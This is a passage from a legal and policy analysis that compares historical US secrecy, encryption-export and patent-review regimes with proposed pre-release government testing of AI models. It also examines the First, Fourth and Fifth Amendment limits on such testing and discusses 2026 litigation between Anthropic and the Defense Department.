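An inventor can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act offers no such escape because it depends on the subject of the information. It defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects, unless the government has declassified the information:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
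- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition contains no exception for private work. Read literally, it means that a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own has created a government secret, even if no official knows the design exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) contrasts this with ordinary classification, which rests on an executive order and covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls in some way.

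Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends the disclosure to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe it will. The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance, as the government did against a magazine in 1979.

### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on public sources, interviews and his own deductions. The Energy Department learned of the article from drafts the magazine circulated for checking. It asked the editors to remove the sections it considered secret, they refused, and the government sued.

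In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication of the article while the case continued. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes factories and rare materials. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He considered delaying publication less harmful than wrongly allowing it, which could be irreversible.

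The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

The case settled little. Warren's order was provisional, other judges don't have to follow a trial court's opinion, and the appeals court never decided whether the government can suppress what a private person works out from public sources. Both sides could claim support from the case, the government because a judge had stopped publication and the magazine because it had eventually published. The injunction also did nothing about the other researcher, who had reached similar conclusions on his own. A ban on releasing one AI model would likewise lose its effect once another developer released something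 comparable.

### The classification of SILEX

The next known use of the power drew far less attention. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified parts of the process, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). The notice takes up less than a page and doesn't identify the secret parts. The department published it because its regulations require an announcement whenever it classifies privately generated information in this way.

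Secrecy News described the decision as the first of its kind in more than twenty years. It later called SILEX a unique case, then corrected itself because the head of the department's classification office knew of at least one other, involving a similar laser technology (Secrecy News).

The United States and Australia signed a cooperation agreement in 2000 and classified the technology in June 2001, according to Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, which carries the company's account. Commercial development continued under both governments' security rules. The Australian government's help mattered because American officials alone would have struggled to control what an Australian company did at home. They would face the same difficulty with a foreign AI developer.

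The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists noted that arms-control advocates had opposed the technology because it might help nuclear weapons spread. The Energy Department had decided what to keep secret, but the commission decided whether the plant could be built. The commission's licensing powers, which include inspecting plants, are much closer to an approval system for AI than the Restricted Data rules are, but they apply to nuclear facilities and materials, not software.

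### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer can release a model without a patent and keep its weights and training methods as trade secrets, in which case the Invention Secrecy Act never applies. If a company did try to patent a new training method and received a secrecy order, it couldn't publish the method. It could probably still sell access to the finished model over the internet, because using the model doesn't show customers how the company trained it.

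The patent system can impose a review because the inventor wants a patent from the government. The closest equivalent for AI would be to make testing a condition of a benefit that developers want, such as a federal contract. A company that didn't need the benefit could still refuse the test.

A review at the time of filing also comes too late if the inventor has already published. Nestor argues that the patent reforms that took effect in 2013 made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for inventors who disclose their work before they file. A secrecy order can't make published information secret again, and open-weight models pose the same problem once their weights are released.

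Restricted Data law fits AI better in one respect, because it applies based on subject matter and a company can't avoid it by skipping paperwork. If a model produced an accurate, still-secret detail of nuclear bomb design, the answer might be Restricted Data. The government could also argue that publishing the weights would disclose whatever nuclear secrets the model could reproduce. That argument is untested. If it succeeded, a company without access to the secrets couldn't know whether releasing its model was lawful, because it couldn't tell whether the model could produce any of them.

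The Energy Department could tell only by questioning the model, and the Restricted Data rules give it no right to demand an unreleased commercial model for this purpose. It would need the developer's consent unless Congress passed a law like the ATOMIC Act.

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to send the government a complete description within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. The duty covers only the description and gives officials no right to test the invention.

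The government can judge most inventions from an explanation. An NSA engineer could judge Nicolai's scrambler from its circuit diagrams, for example. Nobody can judge a frontier model that way, because even its developer doesn't know everything it can do until people have tested it. Congress had little reason to include a testing power in either law, so the laws' long use doesn't show that the government already has one for AI.

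Representative Harrigan's amendment raises the possibility of extending the born-secret idea beyond nuclear technology, which would be difficult. Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons came from government laboratories that kept it secret from the beginning, but biology and computer security developed largely in public, through universities and private companies. A law that made all data on dangerous pathogens secret from creation would put many medical researchers at risk of prosecution for ordinary work, and the existing literature would still be available to anyone training a model.

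Secrecy is also a poor remedy for a model that a company runs on its own computers. Even if the company keeps the weights perfectly secure, a paying customer could still use the model to get effective help with a cyberattack, the kind of danger that worried officials about Fable 5.

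## Precedents: government review of encryption

In 1978, while George Davida and Carl Nicolai were contesting their secrecy orders, the NSA was seeking broader control over private work on encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Over the next few decades, the government asked researchers to submit their papers, licensed encryption exports as if they were weapons, and settled on a short export review that most products now skip. None of these systems required companies to get approval before selling encryption to Americans.

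### Papers that researchers sent by choice

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind most modern encryption. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA accepted that the researchers had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or would learn that their existing codes were weak.

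In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on it. Meyer gave only his home address and warned that publishing such papers might break the law on arms exports. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later said Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman had already asked the agency which subjects to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and told Hellman that the university would defend him, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Hellman presented his students' papers for them that October, and the government took no action.

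Inman first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the proposal was politically "dead on arrival." Relying on the existing arms-export rules was also legally doubtful. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a nonbinding 1978 Justice Department memorandum, which concluded that using those rules to restrain private researchers' ideas was unconstitutional. In the *Hellman Transcript*, Hellman recalls telling Inman that a law wouldn't help much even if the courts upheld it. He argued that the NSA needed researchers on its side, because angry researchers could give a hundred talks about a paper before submitting it for publication.

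At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) describes the voluntary trial they recommended instead in 1981. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would promptly return them with any proposed changes and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but neither the author nor the journal had to comply even after the panel's review.

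Davida dissented because he thought a voluntary system could be a first step toward a compulsory one. Companies had a similar fear when President Trump signed the June 2026 order on AI.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure, a respectable number for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. It found security problems in two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nevertheless calls the system a failure, and quotes a judgement that the intended participants had "all but officially ignored" it. A few cooperative institutions may have submitted many of the papers while most others ignored the procedure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, was routinely sending the NSA all of its cryptography results.

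Accounts of how the practice ended also conflict. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described the practice as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Inman recalled that researchers used it for a decade before it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Possibly nobody formally abolished it and people just stopped sending papers. Inman's explanation is plausible, since a system that relies on personal trust among a few dozen people would be hard to extend to a worldwide software industry.

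The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through review. It had already missed one breakthrough when it approved a grant application from Ron Rivest of MIT, who later used the money to help develop RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. A review of an AI developer's training plans could fail in the same way, because the plans may not reveal what the finished model will do.

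The agency also overestimated the harm to intelligence. Inman later said that foreign users had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he expected. He said that in hindsight he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make the technology available to protect American companies' secrets. This is only one forecast about one technology, but it is a reason to check a reviewer's predictions against what happens after release.

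The government could ask more of researchers it funded. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, a grant on condition that he report any results that might need classification. He would then have to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's next grant and negotiated a different version. The condition was binding, but a researcher could avoid it by turning down the grant.

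Pierce's history of voluntary press censorship also suggests that such schemes work better when participants know what to withhold. In the First World War, newspapers outside the scheme printed what its members had agreed to withhold. In the Second World War, a new censorship office issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to keep out of print, and compliance was generally good, though wartime patriotism surely helped too. The June order's classified threshold for AI models gives developers much less guidance than that code gave editors.

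### Encryption as a munition

The government treated selling encryption abroad differently from publishing papers about it. The State Department included encryption on its Munitions List of items it considered inherently military. A company needed a license to export a listed product, and the NSA had a strong advisory role in the decision.

In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the list. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker with good computers to try them all. The government's Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, had 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. An American company could sell products with these longer keys at home without a license but needed one to sell them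 abroad.

The NSA's influence on that standard was mixed. The agency persuaded IBM, which designed it, to accept a shorter key, which made it easier to break. But some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened the design against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about at the time. Outsiders had trouble telling whether a given change weakened or strengthened the standard, and an AI developer might have the same trouble with the NSA's recommendations for its model.

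In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that used the Data Encryption Standard to encrypt calls, and officials worried that a mass market for such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA algorithm, but custodians would hold a spare key in escrow, which law enforcement could obtain. Nearly all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, but NIST adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994.

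AT&T put Clipper in its phone, but it never became popular with private buyers. A foreign company had little reason to buy a phone when American agencies held a spare key to it. The administration then offered exporters an incentive to include key escrow voluntarily. Under draft criteria that NIST discussed in September 1995, software with keys of up to 64 bits could get a faster export review if it had an escrow feature. In its June 2026 bargain with Anthropic, Commerce also used export permission to obtain commitments that no statute required, though under far more pressure.

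On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export-control list. In his memorandum, he concluded that Commerce could control these products without harming national security (White House, 1996). The Commerce Department implemented the transfer with an interim rule on December 30, according to the GAO.

The transfer didn't end the security agencies' role. The executive order that went with it, Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, let the State, Defense, Energy and Justice departments and the arms-control agency review any license application. Two of its other terms matter for AI:

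- **Foreign competitors.** Export law normally takes account of whether buyers can get a similar product elsewhere. Clinton exempted encryption from those provisions because the relevant facts might be classified. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but didn't have to. A similar rule for AI would have weakened Anthropic's best argument for Fable 5, that other models, including a Chinese one, could do the same thing.
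- **Software as a tool.** The order controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any information it contained. A government lawyer defending controls on model weights could borrow this reasoning, which Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged in court.

### From licenses to reports

In 2000 the Commerce Department largely replaced individual export licenses for commercial encryption with a technical review. For many products, a company submitted a description, waited 30 days and could then export without a license for each sale. It could generally skip the wait for sales to the European Union and eight other countries.

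The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption. Companies could instead register online, export immediately and send a yearly report describing the products they had classified themselves.

The registration requirement has since gone too. The version of the rule in force in February 2025, BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, sorts exports roughly as follows:

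| What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Giving encryption tools to its own foreign subsidiaries or employees for internal use |
| Send a yearly report, due February 1 | Many business products, and components for consumer products |
| File a classification request | High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, products customized for governments, hacking tools, and code-breaking tools |

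The reporting clause no longer covers most finished consumer products. In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* still required the yearly reports to go to both BIS and a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland.

### How a classification request works

License Exception ENC (15 CFR 740.17) is a standing permission to export encryption products without an individual license, as long as the exporter meets its conditions. It doesn't cover sales to embargoed countries such as Iran, and some sales to foreign governments also need a license.

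A company first checks whether its product is on the list of those that need a request. The criteria are mostly technical. For example, a system that links office networks needs a request if it uses keys longer than 80 bits and can encrypt at least 250 megabits per second. Cryptographic chips and software libraries sold as components also need one, as do products that use nonstandard encryption. BIS's *License Exception ENC* explains part of this list to exporters in plainer language.

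The company then files the request through BIS's online system, marking it as an encryption case and entering the product's name and proposed classification. It also answers a technical questionnaire on matters such as the product's algorithms, key lengths and key management. The company doesn't routinely have to submit a working copy, and the rule doesn't require anyone to test one. BIS can ask for more technical information at any time, even after the 30 days. If the company doesn't reply within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, BIS can return the request or suspend permission to export.

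Under the regulation, an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews all the requests and reports, though the regulation doesn't name the NSA. BIS makes the formal decision, and the text doesn't give the coordinator a veto.

The company may export its product after 30 days unless BIS has told it that the product is ineligible. But BIS can pause the 30-day period when it needs more information, or for any other reason related to classifying the product accurately. Suppose BIS registers a complete request for a network gateway on March 1. The company could normally begin selling it to an internet provider in Brazil on March 31. If BIS puts the request on hold from March 11 to March 21, the date moves to April 10. The company can sell the gateway in Texas without filing anything, and in Germany from March 1, because Germany is on a list of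 mostly allied countries for which most products need no wait.

After the review, exporters of the more sensitive products must report their foreign sales twice a year, usually with the recipients' names and addresses. They don't have to report free, anonymous downloads. An exporter also loses the exception for a hacking tool if it has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool to break into systems without permission.

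Under the rule, a company needs a new review if it changes a product's encryption algorithm or another feature that affects eligibility, such as how much data the product can encrypt. It doesn't need one for patches, name changes or ordinary upgrades. If it only lengthens the keys, it can export the product as soon as it sends BIS and the NSA a short certification.

### The same 30 days for an AI model

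The mandatory NSA review in the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes the bill, resembles this process mainly in its timing.

| | Encryption review | Proposed NSA review of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Export of a product with listed technical features | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial modification |
| Content | A description, with more information on request | Access to the model, plus information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
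| Deadline | 30 days, not counting holds | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Default outcome | Export may begin unless BIS objects | Release may go ahead if the government misses its deadline |
| Domestic sales | No wait | Must wait for the review |

An encryption company can usually tell from its product's design whether the product needs a review. An AI developer could do the same for a model if the threshold were based on computing power, but not if it were based on dangerous abilities. The encryption rule on updates is worth copying as far as possible. Commerce could exempt routine fixes to a model and list the changes that always need a review, such as adding tools that let the model act on its own. The line between exempt and reviewable changes would still be less clear than it is for encryption, because even a little retraining can make a large difference.

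BIS and the coordinator can learn most of what they need to know from the product's design. An expert can judge a familiar algorithm with a given key length on paper, although they might miss a flaw in the code. But the NSA would have to run an AI model to judge it. The encryption system's long record is therefore good evidence that companies can tolerate a 30-day security review, but it is little help in judging whether 30 days is enough time to test a model.

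**Deadline and default.** The two defaults are less similar than they look. An encryption review can end in the ordinary course without a response from BIS, which must act to stop the export. Under the AI bill, a developer could disregard the NSA only if the agency missed its deadline. The encryption rule also shows how a firm deadline can be weakened. If Commerce's AI regulations let the NSA pause a review whenever it wanted more information, the 60-day maximum would be much less useful to a developer planning a launch.

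**Domestic sales.** The largest legal difference is that the encryption rule restricts only exports. A company that never exports can ignore it, and an exporter whose product fails the review can still sell it to Americans. The AI bill would restrict domestic sales too, so a developer whose model was held back could not sell it at home, and its American customers would have to wait. Supporters of the bill can cite encryption as a precedent for involving the NSA in reviews of commercial products, but not for keeping those products off the American market.

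### When every release is worldwide

Limiting review to exports protected domestic customers well when a company could sell one version at home and a weaker one abroad. AI companies usually offer the same model over the internet to customers in many countries at once. If Commerce required a 30-day export review for such models, a developer could in theory offer its model to Americans on the first day and to everyone else on the thirty-first. But it would also have to keep out foreign nationals living in the United States, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026. Many developers would probably delay the whole launch, so an export rule would have much the same effect as a rule on domestic release.

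Exceptions like those in the encryption rule could reduce this burden. The rule lets American companies share controlled tools with their foreign employees without a prior review, which Lutnick's original letter to Anthropic did not allow. It also allows immediate sales of most products to customers in the listed countries. With similar exceptions, an AI developer could launch in the United States, Europe and Japan while the review continued and add other countries later. This would weaken security, because a foreign spy could open an account through a company in Germany.

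Online release also makes an export review easier to avoid. If BIS's old advice on remote access still holds, a hosted chatbot could serve users worldwide without triggering the review. Downloadable weights do cross the border, but the exemption for published technology might cover them. The encryption rule similarly requires a classification request for source code only if the code isn't publicly available. An AI rule built the same way might miss both the most widely used closed models and the open ones.

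Congress could close these gaps by defining remote access as an export and by covering published weights. But the rule would still apply only to foreign access. A developer that released a model only to verified Americans would not need an export review, even if the model could help one of them make a pathogen.

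## Constitutional and statutory limits on compelled testing

The encryption rules never kept a product off the American market, so they don't establish whether the government may delay an AI model's domestic release while it runs tests. The Constitution probably lets Congress compel a developer to submit a model for testing and delay its release, if Congress drafts the law with some care. An agency that tried to impose the same duties under existing laws would have a much weaker case.

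Suppose Congress passes a Model Testing Act that covers any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before release, the developer must give a federal agency access to the model or pay a daily fine. It must then wait 30 days while the agency tests the model. The agency's findings are classified, but the developer may release the model on the 31st day regardless of the results.

### Congress's power over commerce

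Congress may regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court explained that this power covers the channels of interstate trade, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. A company that sells a chatbot in all fifty states is engaged in interstate commerce. Congress already requires drug companies to get government approval before they sell a new medicine.

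The Testing Act applies only to developers that want to release their models, and they have usually already bought chips and electricity on a huge scale. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that it is outside the market because it hasn't yet sold the model. In the 2012 health insurance case, five justices agreed that Congress can't use the commerce power to force people into a market they have stayed out of. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves, because of its effect on the national market.

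Drafters can remove most of the remaining doubt by limiting the law to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses this phrase for the private auditors it would license.

### Code, weights and outputs

A law within the commerce power can still violate the First Amendment, which protects computer code to some extent. The two best-known rulings on that protection involved the encryption controls of the 1990s.

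Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed an arms-export license to publish its source code, the human-readable version that programmers write. In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The panel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found the license requirement an unlawful restraint on that speech because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications had no firm deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

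The full court agreed that September to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, though people often cite this ruling as settled law. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein's work.

*Junger v. Daley* is a safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000 the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the export rules had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny". A rule passes this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. The government must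 also show that the harm is real. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed.

Model weights are probably further from speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, adds that no human writes the weights and that experts can barely begin to interpret them. It also argues that a model's answers are not anyone's message, because a chatbot can state facts its makers don't know and opinions they reject. Salib (2024) agrees about the answers but would give AI some weaker protection as a tool for speaking and listening,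 like a loudspeaker.

Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom instead argues from the audience's rights: AI outputs are information, and the public has a constitutional right to receive it, according to TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*. On this view, someone who asks Claude about the history of nerve gas has the same rights as someone who borrows a book on it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes a May 2025 ruling in which a judge doubted whether "words strung together by an LLM are speech." The ruling came in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so it settles very little.

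Barthold's argument is hard to dismiss because the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. It is strongest against a law that stops a model from discussing a subject. The Testing Act would only delay the public release of the whole model by a month, after which the developer could release it unchanged.

The government would also rely on the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about Chinese data collection, which was unrelated to what users said. The Testing Act is harder to defend in this way, because testing whether a model explains how to make a pathogen requires examining the content of its answers.

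By the Lawfare article's reasoning, such a law targets what people can do with the model, not any idea it expresses. The article also notes that courts already allow restrictions on speech that is part of a crime or materially helps foreign terrorists. This argument is strong for pathogens and malware but weaker for some of the harms in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, such as the erosion of civil liberties, because officials testing for those might end up judging a model's political opinions. Congress would make the Testing Act safer from constitutional challenge by limiting the tests to weapons and cyberattacks.

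### Waiting, keeping quiet and reporting

If weights or outputs are speech, the 30-day wait is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such rules are unconstitutional, and the 1979 order against *The Progressive* is a rare exception that no appeals court reviewed. Courts sometimes allow licensing with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film board, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film.

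The Testing Act does fairly well by this standard because the wait always ends after 30 days and no official can refuse permission. It would do worse if the agency could pause the 30-day period whenever it wanted more documents, much as export officials can in an encryption review. It would also do worse if the developer had to obey the agency's recommendations, as under the American AI Security Act. A prompt court hearing would then be essential. The wait would be legally riskiest for open-weight models, because posting a file online for anyone to read looks more like publishing than selling access to a service does.

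Classifying the results creates another prior restraint. Suppose the agency finds that a model can break into a water utility's control system. If the developer may not warn the utility, the law restrains the company's own speech, whether or not weights count as speech. National security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from companies, raise the same issue because the FBI can forbid a company to reveal the demand. In 2008 an appeals court in New York held that the government must justify the gag order in court if the company objects, and Congress later wrote a similar procedure into the law. The Testing Act would need one too. It should also leave developers free to discuss what they learned from their own tests.

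Writing a report for an agency is much more like speech than letting the agency run a model. Courts generally allow the government to require plain facts about a product but are stricter about opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Under the Testing Act, an agency could probably require a company to report how many of 50 malware tasks a model had completed, but requiring it to explain whether its model threatens democracy would likely lead to a lawsuit.

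Legal commentators worry most about mandatory public disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI warns that laws requiring companies to publish information about their AI systems can face First Amendment scrutiny. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a disclosure rule may be unconstitutional if its costs make it harder for companies to compete with larger rivals. Reports that go only to a testing agency carry less constitutional risk, and the computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

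### Access as a search

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. An inspector usually needs a warrant to enter a factory without the owner's consent, but a judge can issue one under a general inspection plan without evidence that the owner broke the law. The government can also subpoena records, but before punishing a company for refusing, it must let the company ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand.

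The Supreme Court applied this rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners had no opportunity to object first.

There is a narrow exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

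- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must tell owners what to expect and limit the time, place and scope of the inspections.

In *Patel*, the Court counted only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, even though governments had regulated them for centuries. Frontier AI has hardly any history of close regulation. The government could answer that running a hotel isn't inherently dangerous, whereas some models could help people make weapons.

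Even if a court accepted that, the necessity condition would be a problem. A pre-launch model test doesn't depend on surprise, unlike a junkyard inspection, where an owner who was warned could get rid of a stolen engine overnight.

The Testing Act could avoid relying on the exception by having the agency send a written demand and giving the developer ten days to challenge it before a judge, with no fines in the meantime. The 30-day wait would start only when the developer provided access, so a company couldn't use up the time in court. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, has fines of at least $1 million a day and no such hearing, which makes it vulnerable to a *Patel* challenge. Its open-ended requests for code, training data and weights make it more vulnerable. A court would more readily approve a demand for access through an interface, with weights available only when the agency explained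 why it needed them.

### Trade secrets and the promise of confidentiality

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that the ruling matters a great deal to AI companies because trade-secret law is often the only protection they have for their work. Copyright, for instance, requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights.

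Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to get permission to sell pesticides. The agency could then consider the data when reviewing a competitor's application, and could disclose some of it to the public. Whether that use or disclosure was a taking depended on the legal guarantees in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
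|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, with reuse and disclosure on stated terms | No |

Merely giving data to the agency was not a taking, since Monsanto knew the terms and received permission to sell its product in return.

A confidentiality promise would therefore help defend the Testing Act against a claim for compensation as long as the agency kept it, because the developer would still have its secret and would struggle to show a loss. If officials then gave the weights to a rival, the promise would become the developer's best evidence that the government owed it money. The promise should also cover test records. Musser notes that outsiders who see only a model's inputs and outputs can use them to train a cheaper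 copy.

Congress could instead refuse to promise secrecy, which would make it easier to share or publish what the agency received. Musser reports that some scholars think this would defeat any claim for compensation, but others argue that the government can't make a company give up its property rights to get a license.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* helps the second group. A federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the government cited *Monsanto* in its defense. The Court said that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit, but selling raisins is not. A developer would argue that selling a chatbot is like selling raisins, and the government would argue that selling a model that can write malware is more like selling a pesticide. The government's argument seems stronger for the most capable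 models, and Congress could strengthen it by describing specific dangers in the statute.

Congress should also provide a way to claim compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, partly because it offered them no payment. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of the data to arbitration first. A similar procedure could let a developer whose secrets leaked win damages without a court striking down the Testing Act.

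The 30-day wait is unlikely to be a taking by itself. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, and a month's delay in selling software is much shorter.

### Contesting a result the developer can't see

Due process requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to respond when it deprives them of liberty or property. How much process they get, and whether it comes before or after the government acts, depends on the stakes, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed.

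As written, the Testing Act attaches no legal consequence to a bad result, so a developer would have trouble showing that the result deprived it of liberty or property. Courts generally don't treat reputational damage alone as such a loss. The developer's claim would be much stronger if the result blocked a model's release, caused the developer to lose federal contracts or led to an export ban.

The most useful precedent for a secret finding is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. A developer could likewise expect an unclassified summary of why its model failed. The summary might not help much if the real reason was a classified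 intelligence report.

Two 2026 rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department show how differently judges can treat supply-chain designations. The rulings concerned separate designations under different statutes.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had penalized the company without first giving it the hearing it was due, and had shown no urgency that would excuse this. The government's entire official rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models inside military systems, which the government later abandoned. An independent reviewer with a security clearance might have caught that mistake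 before it did any damage.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that a chance to respond afterward was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The statute covered anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority applied this to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson objected that this reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced a contract term the government disliked. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,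 and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The September ruling favors the government, but it gives less support to a testing law with a built-in waiting period. An agency that has a model for 30 days would struggle to argue that it had no time to hear from the developer. Courts might still let the hearing come later if a test revealed an immediate danger.

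The rulings also differ on retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, while the appeals court found that the government acted because the company refused to accept a contract term. A developer that refused access under the Testing Act could therefore not avoid a fine merely by citing its past criticism of the government. But a company that had criticized officials could more plausibly claim retaliation if they chose which companies to test than if the law set a fixed computing threshold.

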